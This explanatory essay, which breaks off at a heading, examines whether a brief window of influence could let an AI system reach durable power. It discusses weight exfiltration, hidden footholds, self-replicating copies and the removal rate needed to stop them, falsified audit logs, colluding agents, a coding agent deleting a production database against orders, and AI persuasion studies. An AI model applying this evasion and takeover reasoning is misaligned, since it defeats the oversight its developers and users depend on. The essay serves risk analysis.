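# Turning a brief window of influence into durable power: continued effort, later checks and self-sustaining actions

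## What a brief window is, and what it takes for power to last

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a short advantage can turn into lasting power. The problem is older than AI, and an invented case illustrates most of it. Late one evening, an intruder talks a night guard into opening the door of an office building. For the next nine hours, the intruder can go anywhere and read anything. At eight, the staff arrive, the day guard asks for a badge and somebody calls the police. To have lasting control, the intruder must still hold the building after that.

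The nine hours are a brief window, a period of minutes to days in which an actor can do something it normally cannot. Holding the building the next morning takes durable power, the ability to keep getting one's way after others have noticed and tried to stop it. If an intruder hides in the basement for a month, that is poor evidence of durable power, because nobody has yet tried to throw him out.

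He needs follow-through to keep control of the building after getting in through an open door, meaning the further actions, resources and cooperation without which the first success fades. He has to bar the doors, feed himself and perhaps win over the day guard. He also faces a verification bottleneck, because his gain has to survive the checks that others make afterwards. These checks are a badge check and a phone call in an office, and audits, reviews, votes and investigations in a company or a state.

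He could avoid much of this trouble by copying the master key overnight. He could then go home and come back whenever he likes. Copying the key is a self-sustaining action, meaning that its effect persists or grows without further effort from the person who did it. But the copy stops working once the owner changes the locks, so a self-sustaining action can still fail a later check.

### Models, weights and agents

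An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training process adjusts these weights. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman describe training as a search, using a great deal of data and computation, for the weights that do best on a chosen objective. The search is expensive, but it produces a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model. This is why people worry about weight exfiltration, in which a person or the model itself copies the weights out of the developer's control.

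An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. An agent's brief window might be one conversation, one night of access to a company's servers, or a single unmonitored action. The agent could use it to gain a foothold, which is unauthorised access to a computer system that the agent can use again later, or to start a rogue deployment, which is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

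### Fast tasks and long plans

The difference between gaining power briefly and keeping it matters for AI systems in particular because they may be far ahead of people on tasks that take minutes or hours without being as far ahead on plans that take months or years.

The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The main source of these figures is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that a model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps.

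*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the speed advantage holds for tasks of this size, an intruder might fit a week of skilled work into a night or two.

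Models did worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training has helped most on tasks where a program can simply check the answer, which is not possible for either of these.

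In a January note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because every task in its suite was self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. METR saw no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon would do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback, since the tasks included no back-and-forth with a person. Holding on to power looks much more like months-long work than like these tasks, because it involves other people, some of them hostile, and nobody provides a specification.

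Simulated businesses come a little closer. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each run a start-up for one simulated year, with employees, a growing payroll and some adversarial clients. Each model had three runs and began with $200,000. Only three models consistently finished with more, although the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulation of corporate finance, the firm survived to the end in 16% of the AI trials, while both human experts' firms survived. Five of the 11 models failed every time. According to *CEO-Bench* (2026), one reason such settings are hard is that feedback is late and noisy, and a mistake may show up only months later, through lost customers or a damaged reputation.

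These results need some discounting because the finance and start-up simulations tested models from early 2026, which newer models have since surpassed, and because a business simulation is very different from a contest for control. But evidence from actual workplaces supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that real research work is messier than the benchmarks, that the tasks AI can finish there are far shorter than forecasts built on METR's chart imply, and that this gap is widening. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, a leading developer that he says has not released comparable detail.

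It is clearer that the gap exists than how much it affects follow-through. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information persists between sessions. Software that keeps summarising the work so far can help an agent get through a long task even when the model can read only a little at a time. A model's short memory is therefore weak evidence that it could never follow anything through. The poor results on judgment and sustained management are stronger evidence, but those could change within a year or two.

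### The two positions

One side holds that short wins fade unless someone keeps acting, finds resources, keeps many people cooperating and survives later checks. Barak and Edelman add that superior skill matters less over longer time horizons. They say a takeover plan might require, for example, founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

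The other side holds that one well-chosen act can be self-sustaining. Copying a model's weights or gaining control of infrastructure that other people depend on might be such an act. If so, an AI system would only need to be good enough at the short task, and its copies, or people who had no choice but to cooperate, could do any work that remained.

### Three outcomes that people run together

Warnings about AI often combine very different events. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. The magazine notes that such a short timetable is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. The difference between the two events matters more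 here than the date, because a disaster can kill many people without putting anyone new in charge.

A brief window of influence can lead to three different outcomes. The first is a single harmful event, such as a theft, a blackout or a massacre, after which the actor holds no power. The second is a temporary gain, such as when a junta rules for some months or a hacker reads a ministry's mail until an engineer notices. The third is power that others cannot undo. The dispute over brief windows is only about the third outcome, but the other two can also be terrible, and a single harmful event may well do more damage than a quiet seizure of control.

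The nearest published scheme is that of Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and judged only 12 concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. They sort outcomes by severity, which is how many people a scenario affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three degrees result:

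- Deviation covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Their account of persistence is useful because it separates two tasks. People have to stop the AI system from taking further harmful actions, and they have to stop any process it has already started. Switching off the agent achieves only the first. A self-sustaining action is dangerous because it continues after the agent is off.

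Still, the scheme fits this question imperfectly. An AI system, or a small group using one, that permanently controlled a government would have durable power even if nobody died. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain. They also use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot separate a costly disaster that ends in a week from a permanent hold on power that does little economic damage. That distinction is central to whether a brief window leads to lasting power. A closer match is the concept of domination, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes from earlier work by Bales and which means AI systems actively exercising power over humans.

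Official definitions of loss of control differ in a similar way. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They think the EU definition could cover this case but the report's could not, because people easily regained control.

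The point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, may come before anyone sees a takeover. Neither definition captures this well. A copied file or a hidden foothold might already have decided the outcome while every office still looked normal. It might also have decided nothing, and for some time it would be hard to tell which from the outside.

### Four questions to put to a case

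We can compare cases as different as a coup and a computer intrusion by asking what the actor gained, what had to happen next for the gain to last, who could check it and when, and how the case ended.

The wiped database shows how the four questions work. The deletion did harm, but it gave the agent nothing it could use again, and no further step would have turned it into control of the company. The people who ran the database could check as soon as they noticed their data was missing, and they ended up back in charge. If the agent had used the same access to create a hidden administrator account, the first three answers would be different, and the fourth would depend on whether anyone later reviewed the list of accounts.

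The question about checks has two parts because the outcome often depends on timing. An auditor who arrives after a year can undo some actions, such as a fraudulent transfer that a bank can reverse, but not others, such as the release of a file that strangers have already copied. It also matters whether the person who notices has the authority and the nerve to act.

### What past cases can show about AI

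Cases relevant to the dispute come from persuasion experiments, coups, hidden access to software and infrastructure, the 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, copied model weights, and planted changes that later AI models inherit. Some of these cases involve AI directly, while in many of the others people did everything themselves.

Human cases can show why power lasts or fails to last. If plotters seized a capital overnight and lost it within three days because the provincial garrisons refused their orders, then giving orders from the capital was not enough. Anyone who claims that an AI system would do better has to explain who would obey it. Similarly, if someone of ordinary ability once turned a single night into decades of rule, then lasting power does not require superhuman long-range planning.

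We cannot derive a probability for AI from such cases. Unlike a human plotter, an AI system could make a thousand copies of itself, and it might not need some of the cooperation that a junta needs, though it would still depend on chips, electricity and the people who maintain both. Barak and Edelman also stress that the relevant opponents of a scheming AI system are people with powerful AI tools of their own, which defenders in the last century did not have. Stix and colleagues met a related difficulty when they looked for usable definitions of lost control in defence, aviation and nuclear power, because those fields have not had to deal with a system that itself acts to cause the loss.

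The historical record is also biased. Plots that collapsed at the planning stage rarely leave much evidence, so failures may be more common than they appear. For hidden access, the record undercounts successes instead, because nearly all the known cases are ones that somebody eventually discovered, and nobody can count the rest.

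## The two arguments, and the arithmetic behind them

The 2022 essay by Barak and Edelman is still the fullest case that short-term wins fade. They assume that some future AI system will far outperform everyone alive today in many fields, and they expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they doubt that such a system would end up in charge as a result.

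### What a takeover would need

Barak and Edelman argue that people lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first is that a powerful AI system with long-term goals will exist. Long-term goals here are those that require planning on the scale of a world takeover, over years and involving many people. Barak and Edelman accept this hypothesis for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key fields only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful, so a company or country using only short-term AI would fall badly behind. They think the evidence is against this second hypothesis.

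Here, "short-term AI" means any system, however capable, whose work people can judge as it stands, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a mix of shares to hold for a week. The term excludes work like planning a country's economic strategy for the next generation, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the country has carried it out.

The second hypothesis matters because a rogue system would face people whose own short-term AI writes their code, finds their security holes and watches for intruders. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Unless the all-AI firm decisively beats its rival, its superior intelligence is not enough to give it control.

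They expect a close contest because extra information-processing power helps less as the time horizon lengthens. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation beats simple methods by a wide margin over days to weeks. Further out, the errors of every method level off at the same point, and a supercomputer does no better than a rule of thumb. They think business and politics behave similarly, because results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If so, an AI would far outclass humans as an engineer but have a much smaller advantage, if any, as a chief executive.

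Their numerical evidence for this is thin, and comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions reward raw cognitive skill less than medicine does. But a firm may choose its head for many reasons besides ability, and experience also counts. Edelman, commenting on LessWrong as benedelman, later agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point, and said that the lack of good evidence on intelligence and long-range planning was a major reason for his own doubt about the thesis.

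### A plan that does not fit into one night

Barak and Edelman mention companies, political campaigns and secret laboratories as parts of a takeover plan, but these take longer than a brief window of influence. The plotter doesn't choose election dates, and a secret laboratory has to escape notice for as long as it exists.

The argument about horizons adds a less obvious difficulty. Suppose an AI system has one unwatched night and aims to have power a year later. If even a very capable forecaster can't predict events a year ahead, the system can't plan the whole year's moves that night. It has to see, for example, how a court rules or whether a partner backs out, and then change the plan. So it needs to be able to observe and act repeatedly after the window has closed.

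This doesn't settle the matter, because an actor that can't predict far ahead may still be able to correct its course along the way. A sailor can't forecast the wind a month ahead, yet she can cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every hour. An AI system that is far better than people at short-term adjustments might therefore be far better at reaching a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman would reply that the defenders' short-term AI makes the same adjustments for their side. Correcting course also requires continued influence, which an actor with a brief window loses when the window closes.

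What the actor leaves behind therefore matters a great deal. A stolen password can't revise a plan by itself, but it lets someone return and do so. A running copy of the model could go on observing and correcting on its own. Money and computing power are also useful in almost any future, so an actor that spent its night acquiring them would need to foresee much less than one that tried to determine the outcome of an election.

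### Whether the defenders can trust their own AI

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied at length in the comments under the essay. He agreed with a good deal of Barak and Edelman's argument, including the claim that AI will have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. He also shared their scepticism that an AI system would outwit humanity with an incomprehensibly deep plan. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20%, which he thought was enough to worry about.

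One of his objections concerns the people aided by short-term AI. If AI systems are superhuman at short tasks, people will come to depend on them to prevent or contain bad behaviour by other AI systems. If many of those systems don't share human aims, the ones people depend on may help the ones behaving badly. Edelman asked whether this assumed that the protective systems had long-term goals of their own, which led them to cooperate with one another. The question is fair, because a system whose only goal is to finish today's report has no obvious reason to join a plot that would achieve its aim next year.

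Christiano's most important disagreement is with Barak and Edelman's case against the second hypothesis. He thinks they overlook ways that short-term training could produce long-term goals. In one example, a company wants an AI system to write good code. It can have people read the code and judge the reasoning, or it can run the code and reward whatever gets good results in the first hour. Rewarding results probably produces better code, but it also rewards a system that fakes user reports or tampers with logs. The company later notices, labels those cases as mistakes and trains on them. The system may then learn not to tamper, or it may instead learn to avoid only the tampering that people would eventually catch, which requires it to care about what happens long after the task is over.

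When an agent has influence only briefly, its tampering matters as much as its goals, because later checks rely on records. An agent that is only good at short tasks could still use its one night of influence to falsify the records an auditor will read next month, and the false entries would remain without further effort.

Edelman replied that hiding nearly all tampering sounds very hard, even for a superhuman system. He argued that people would notice some of the damage and be alarmed, and that companies would act because it cost them money. Another commenter compared the problem to climate change, where decades of solid data have not produced an adequate response. Edelman answered that nearly all the harm from fossil fuels falls on people other than the emitters, whereas a firm with a misaligned AI system is more like a firm with a crooked employee. He conceded that if the harm did fall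 mostly on outsiders, he would accept the pessimistic argument.

A further reply in the thread under Barak and Edelman's essay accepted that people would notice a good deal of the tampering, but argued that developers can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits. The visible symptom then disappears whether or not the cause has gone. This seems to me the stronger side of the exchange, since noticing a fault only helps if the repair fixes the cause. But the argument needs the same failure to occur across many systems, and Edelman's point that deception would have to appear extremely consistently is a real obstacle.

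### What Barak has written since

The 2022 essay left open whether an AI system could carry out plans that run for years. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, has since become more impressed by AI's ability to plan. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he points to an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages. He takes this as clear proof that the model can "conceive and execute long-term plans".

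The proof is only partial evidence about power, because a geometry problem has no opponent and doesn't change while the model works on it. The 2022 argument was about settings where other people keep acting and changing the situation, and a long proof doesn't test that.

Barak's optimism now rests more on how models misbehave. He describes current failures as "bounded misalignment". A model might cheat on a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks an obvious rule, but the failure is still related to the task. Models generally don't pretend to work while pursuing a goal of their own. If so, a developer can have one copy do a job and another report on it, and the two won't conspire. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he calls this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far.

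This answers Christiano directly and makes their disagreement testable. Barak says he can't rule out that scheming will emerge as models improve, and that if it did, even measuring a model's alignment would become hard. The Hugging Face breach, in which many of OpenAI's agents acted together, counts against relying on copies not to collude.

He also thinks a gradual loss of control is more realistic than one system suddenly escaping and outwitting everybody. In the gradual version, each generation of AI helps build the next, and the systems run inside companies and security agencies that trust them. He expects AI to help computer security defenders more than attackers in the end, although attackers may adopt it sooner. Earlier adoption by attackers could still open a brief window, even if he is right about the long run.

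### Losing before anyone takes over

The opposing argument starts from the point of no return. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date that matters, and that it could come years before any AI system gives orders.

Kokotajlo offers three examples:

- A superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own.
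- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- Persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

These are all slow changes in what people can agree to do, and Kokotajlo himself allows that influence might drain away over several years. His argument shows that a takeover can be settled before it is visible, but not that a single short act could settle it. A short act could do so only if the slow changes had already brought people close to that point.

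*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI systems will not have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand over control willingly. A system powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably also be the most useful one available, so businesses will already have connected it to everything. MIRI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but the essay gives one writer's view rather than the institute's.

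The essay's main example is two investment firms with equally good trading AI. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. Barak and Edelman had predicted the opposite for company strategy, where they thought a sensible board would not blindly trust an AI chief executive.

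Both arguments could be right, because the two examples give feedback at different speeds. A trading firm knows within days whether trust pays, but a board that adopts a ten-year strategy has to wait years to find out and has little reason to stop asking questions in the meantime. People may therefore hand over work with fast, measurable results first. That is only partly reassuring, because running a power grid or a payment network consists largely of such work, and everyone else depends on those systems.

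The second half of the MIRI essay is about taking control back. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour, but critics objected to the cost and danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Switching off an AI system that hospitals and businesses rely on would be much harder, and would get harder with each generation. A hospital that now saves 200 patients a week with AI can't go back to saving 100 without appearing to kill the other 100.

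The Edison story is weak evidence of how people would respond to an emergency, since nobody in it was in danger. Barak, writing on Windows on Theory about a possible pause in AI development, contrasts the quick reaction to COVID-19 with the slow reaction to climate change and is unsure which of them AI would resemble. A visible attack might get a quick response, but a slow transfer of control probably wouldn't.

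Barak now partly shares this worry. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he writes that the temptation to give AI more control for economic or military advantage may be hard to resist, and that power concentrated in a few organisations or in AI itself could be the "default path". He still thinks voters, legislators and institutions can refuse that path. MIRI's writer thinks they physically could but won't without new ways of coordinating.

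### Why more power for AI need not mean less for people

People can hand over a task and still control the result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. A system that schedules a hospital's operations has gained power over when and where patients have surgery. If doctors can overrule it and more patients get treated, the people involved may have more control over what they care about. They lose power when they can no longer overrule the system, or when doing so is so difficult or harmful that nobody will.

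Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) between what an AI system is capable of and its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They look for safety in the step from capability to power. For example, a highly capable system can't empty a bank account it has no access to. On this view, organisations decide how much power a system's capabilities give it when they grant permissions, set limits and keep people in charge of particular decisions.

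A brief window is a lapse in those arrangements, such as a night when the system has access that nobody meant it to have. The distinction is still useful because it prompts us to ask what the system can reach with that access and whether somebody can withdraw it in the morning. It is least useful where organisations have already granted wide permissions for good commercial reasons, which is the situation MIRI's writer expects.

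### Ten steps in a row

Simple arithmetic shows how much each side depends on its assumptions. The companies, campaigns and laboratories in Barak and Edelman's argument depend on a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. For an even chance overall, each step needs about a 93% chance of success, and for a 90% chance overall, each needs about 99%.

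An AI system might be able to try many times. With 20 independent tries at 11% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. But a failed try can alert the defender. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the whole campaign, the chance of success falls to about 54%. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending it, the chance of success falls to 19%, compared with 11% for a single try. Attempts that leave no trace, such as guessing at a design on one's own computer, therefore favour the attacker much more than attempts that somebody sees.

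The tries may not be independent either. If all 20 fail for the same reason, such as the target having no outside connection, they give no better chance of success than one. The chain calculation can also understate the actor's chances. An actor that notices a failed step and can retry it once raises its chance at that step from 80% to 96%, and its chance over ten steps from 11% to 66%. The result also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. Splitting one step into three and giving each an 80% chance makes a takeover look less likely, even with no new evidence.

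Barak and Edelman used the same arithmetic in 2022 to explain why it is hard to train AI for long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only at the end and each step may lead to a dead end, the system rarely reaches a reward to learn from. With an 80% chance of success at each step, about one run in nine gets through ten steps, and about one in 70,000 gets through 50. They wrote that the method had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, now that models finish week-long tasks.

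Those tasks give a rough length for each step. The newest figure, which Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week. Suppose this is the horizon at 50% success and a fatal error is equally likely in every hour of work. The horizon at 80% would then be about a third as long, or just over a day and a half. METR measures the 80% horizon separately, and a measured value could be quite different. On these assumptions, ten steps of that length would take about three weeks, with the same 11% chance of finishing. The chance of six months' unbroken work without a fatal error would be about one in 67 million.

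That number counts against long plans, but it would rise quickly if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon would reach six months in about 17 months, and a model would have a 90% chance of completing a six-month task after about 27 months. Both the continued trend and the constant error rate are large assumptions. A model that repairs its own mistakes does better than the formula predicts, but one facing opponents who adapt may do much worse, because the tasks used for these measurements have no such opponents.

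### A steady risk of discovery

Longer plans also give others more time to discover them. Suppose an intruder has a hidden account, and each week there is a 10% chance that somebody finds and removes it. The chance that it survives 26 weeks is 0.9 to the power of 26, or about 6%. About half of such accounts would be gone within seven weeks. At a weekly risk of 1%, 77% would survive the half-year. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the weekly risk, which defenders can rarely measure.

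Barak's point about monitors applies here. If one monitor has a 10% chance of catching the intruder in a given week, ten independent monitors together have a 65% chance. Adding monitors doesn't help if they collude with the intruder.

A constant risk is unrealistic because some gains are much better hidden than others. If half of them face a 19% weekly risk and the other half 1%, the average at the start is still 10%, but about 39% survive the 26 weeks, compared with 6% under a constant 10% risk. Nearly all the survivors are the well-hidden ones. Defenders who estimated the average risk from the intrusions they caught early would therefore be too confident about the rest.

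Risk also changes with behaviour and timing. An unused account is hard to notice, but it gives its owner no power. Using it to move money or change an order creates new evidence. Audits and elections come on particular dates, so a gain might be safe for eleven months and then face one severe test.

An actor may not need its gains to last half a year. At a weekly risk of 10%, about 66% of gains last four weeks. If the actor can do something irreversible in that time, later discovery will be too late to undo it. Discovery also may not lead to removal if the person who finds the account lacks the authority to close it or depends on whoever controls it.

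### Copies against removals

The arithmetic is different when a gain can multiply. Suppose that each running copy of an AI model produces new copies at a rate *b*, that defenders remove each copy at a rate *d*, and that copies act independently. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the line of copies is certain to die out eventually. If *b* is greater than *d*, a line that starts with *n* copies dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)^*n*.

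The formula comes from considering the first thing that happens to a single copy. If *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2 per week, the first event is a removal with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and a new copy with probability 60%. A new copy makes two lines, and both have to die out for the population to die out. So the chance of dying out, *q*, satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², and the solution that applies is *q* = 2/3.

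One copy therefore has a 67% chance of dying out, even though copying outpaces removal. With five copies the chance is 13%, and with ten it is under 2%. The line is most likely to die out early, when a few chance removals can end it. An actor with a brief window would therefore benefit from making several copies before the window closes, and defenders gain most by acting while there are few copies.

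If the rates were reversed, defenders would be certain to eliminate the copies eventually. But 100 copies would take about 46 weeks on average to dwindle to one, and they could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

The growth rate won't stay fixed in practice. Copies need computers, and the cost of running a large model limits how fast they can spread. Defenders who discover one copy will look harder for the others. And a surviving copy isn't necessarily powerful, since it may spend all its effort staying hidden and paying for its computers.

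The formula's most serious fault is that it assumes defenders remove copies one at a time. Copies of one model may share a software flaw, a stolen password or a cloud provider, and a defender who finds that common element can remove them all at once. If there is a 10% chance of this each week, at most about 6% of lines survive 26 weeks, however many copies they began with, just as for a single hidden account. To benefit from having many copies, the actor has to spread them across systems that don't fail together, which takes more work and skill than just making the copies and may well take longer than a night.

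## A short persuasive conversation

An AI system with a brief window of influence and no special access may still be able to talk to someone. If it can persuade that person in one conversation to hand over a password, approve a payment or change sides, it gains something it couldn't take by itself. The value of that gain depends largely on whether the person has to stay persuaded.

### The AI-box games

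The best-known attempt to test this is a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman AI would talk its keepers into releasing it, while others thought developers could contain a dangerous AI by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. No such AI existed, so he offered to play the part himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve never to give in and would receive $10 for holding out. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours.

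Yudkowsky won that game in March 2002 and a second one in July, with $20 at stake. People later offered him thousands of dollars to try it on them, and he played three more times, winning the first game and losing the other two, before he stopped. Others have since had mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins and proposes changes to the rules. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

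Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after his second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The other rules matter more here. One gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and may not talk to friends during the game. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to test a cancer cure the AI has supplied, the AI player decides how the test turns out.

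These rules suit the narrow question of whether words alone can change the mind of someone determined not to change it, but they also remove every later check. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could open the box but had no right to, and left them for others to run. A commenter on the lost game wrote that with a real AI he would probably think it over for a night and ask some other smart people, which the game doesn't allow.

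The players also agree to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. He may well be right, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the gatekeeper gave in to something a real AI could use, or to something that only made sense in a game with $10 at stake. A trusted third party could read the log and report on just that point, as someone suggested in a later discussion. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

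So the games are evidence that a person can sometimes change a confident gatekeeper's mind when the gatekeeper decides alone. We can't infer from the games how often that happens or what a real AI system would do.

### How long a changed mind stays changed

Experiments with real AI systems have larger samples and published methods, and several retested participants later. For some time, the main evidence that a short conversation could have a lasting effect was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the model about something else.

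On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 12.3 points more in a second experiment. Costello and his co-authors questioned the first group again after ten days and two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. When they assumed that the 14% who dropped out had gone straight back to their old beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points.

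These figures come from the original paper, which turned out to have problems. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes a notice from *Science*, the journal that published the paper. Costello and colleagues had told the journal that the paper and the published analysis used different rules for screening participants, and that errors in the public data made some values hard to reproduce. In September 2026 they released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. Their summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

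Political opinions seem to drift back much sooner. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion from talking to GPT-4o remained.

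The longest follow-up so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000.

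The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. On a scale of 0 to 100, they moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

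In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered, most of them about ten months after taking part. Among these people, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI systems therefore kept their lead over the humans, but most of their effect had faded. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, although the declines are too large for that to matter much.

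Together, the two political studies suggest that the fading slows over time. If the shift in opinion kept shrinking by 60% every month, as it did in the first month of the 2025 study, almost none of it would be left after ten months. In the later study, about a seventh survived. The comparison is loose because the models, issues and participants differed. Still, a conversation seems to leave most people roughly where they started, with a small lasting change.

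Two other studies from 2026 report no fading, but neither is strong evidence that effects last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift the moral judgments of about 50 people. The average shift in its direction nearly doubled, from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but judgments also drifted the same way after a neutral conversation. The difference between the two conditions went from 0.107 to 0.128, which is hardly a change in so small a sample.

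The other study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), measured how ready 400 participants were to admit that they could be wrong. The effect after 14 days was almost the same as on the day of the conversation, but given the margin of error, it could have faded by about half. Two weeks is also a short follow-up compared with those in the political studies.

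The lasting effect on conspiracy beliefs is still the exception. One plausible explanation is that the news, friends and party loyalty push a changed political opinion back to where it was, whereas few people regularly hear arguments for a conspiracy theory they used to believe. Another is that the model in the conspiracy experiment answered each person's own evidence point by point. The studies weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. An actor who wanted lasting support on a contested question should probably expect results closer to those of the political studies.

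### Opinions and actions

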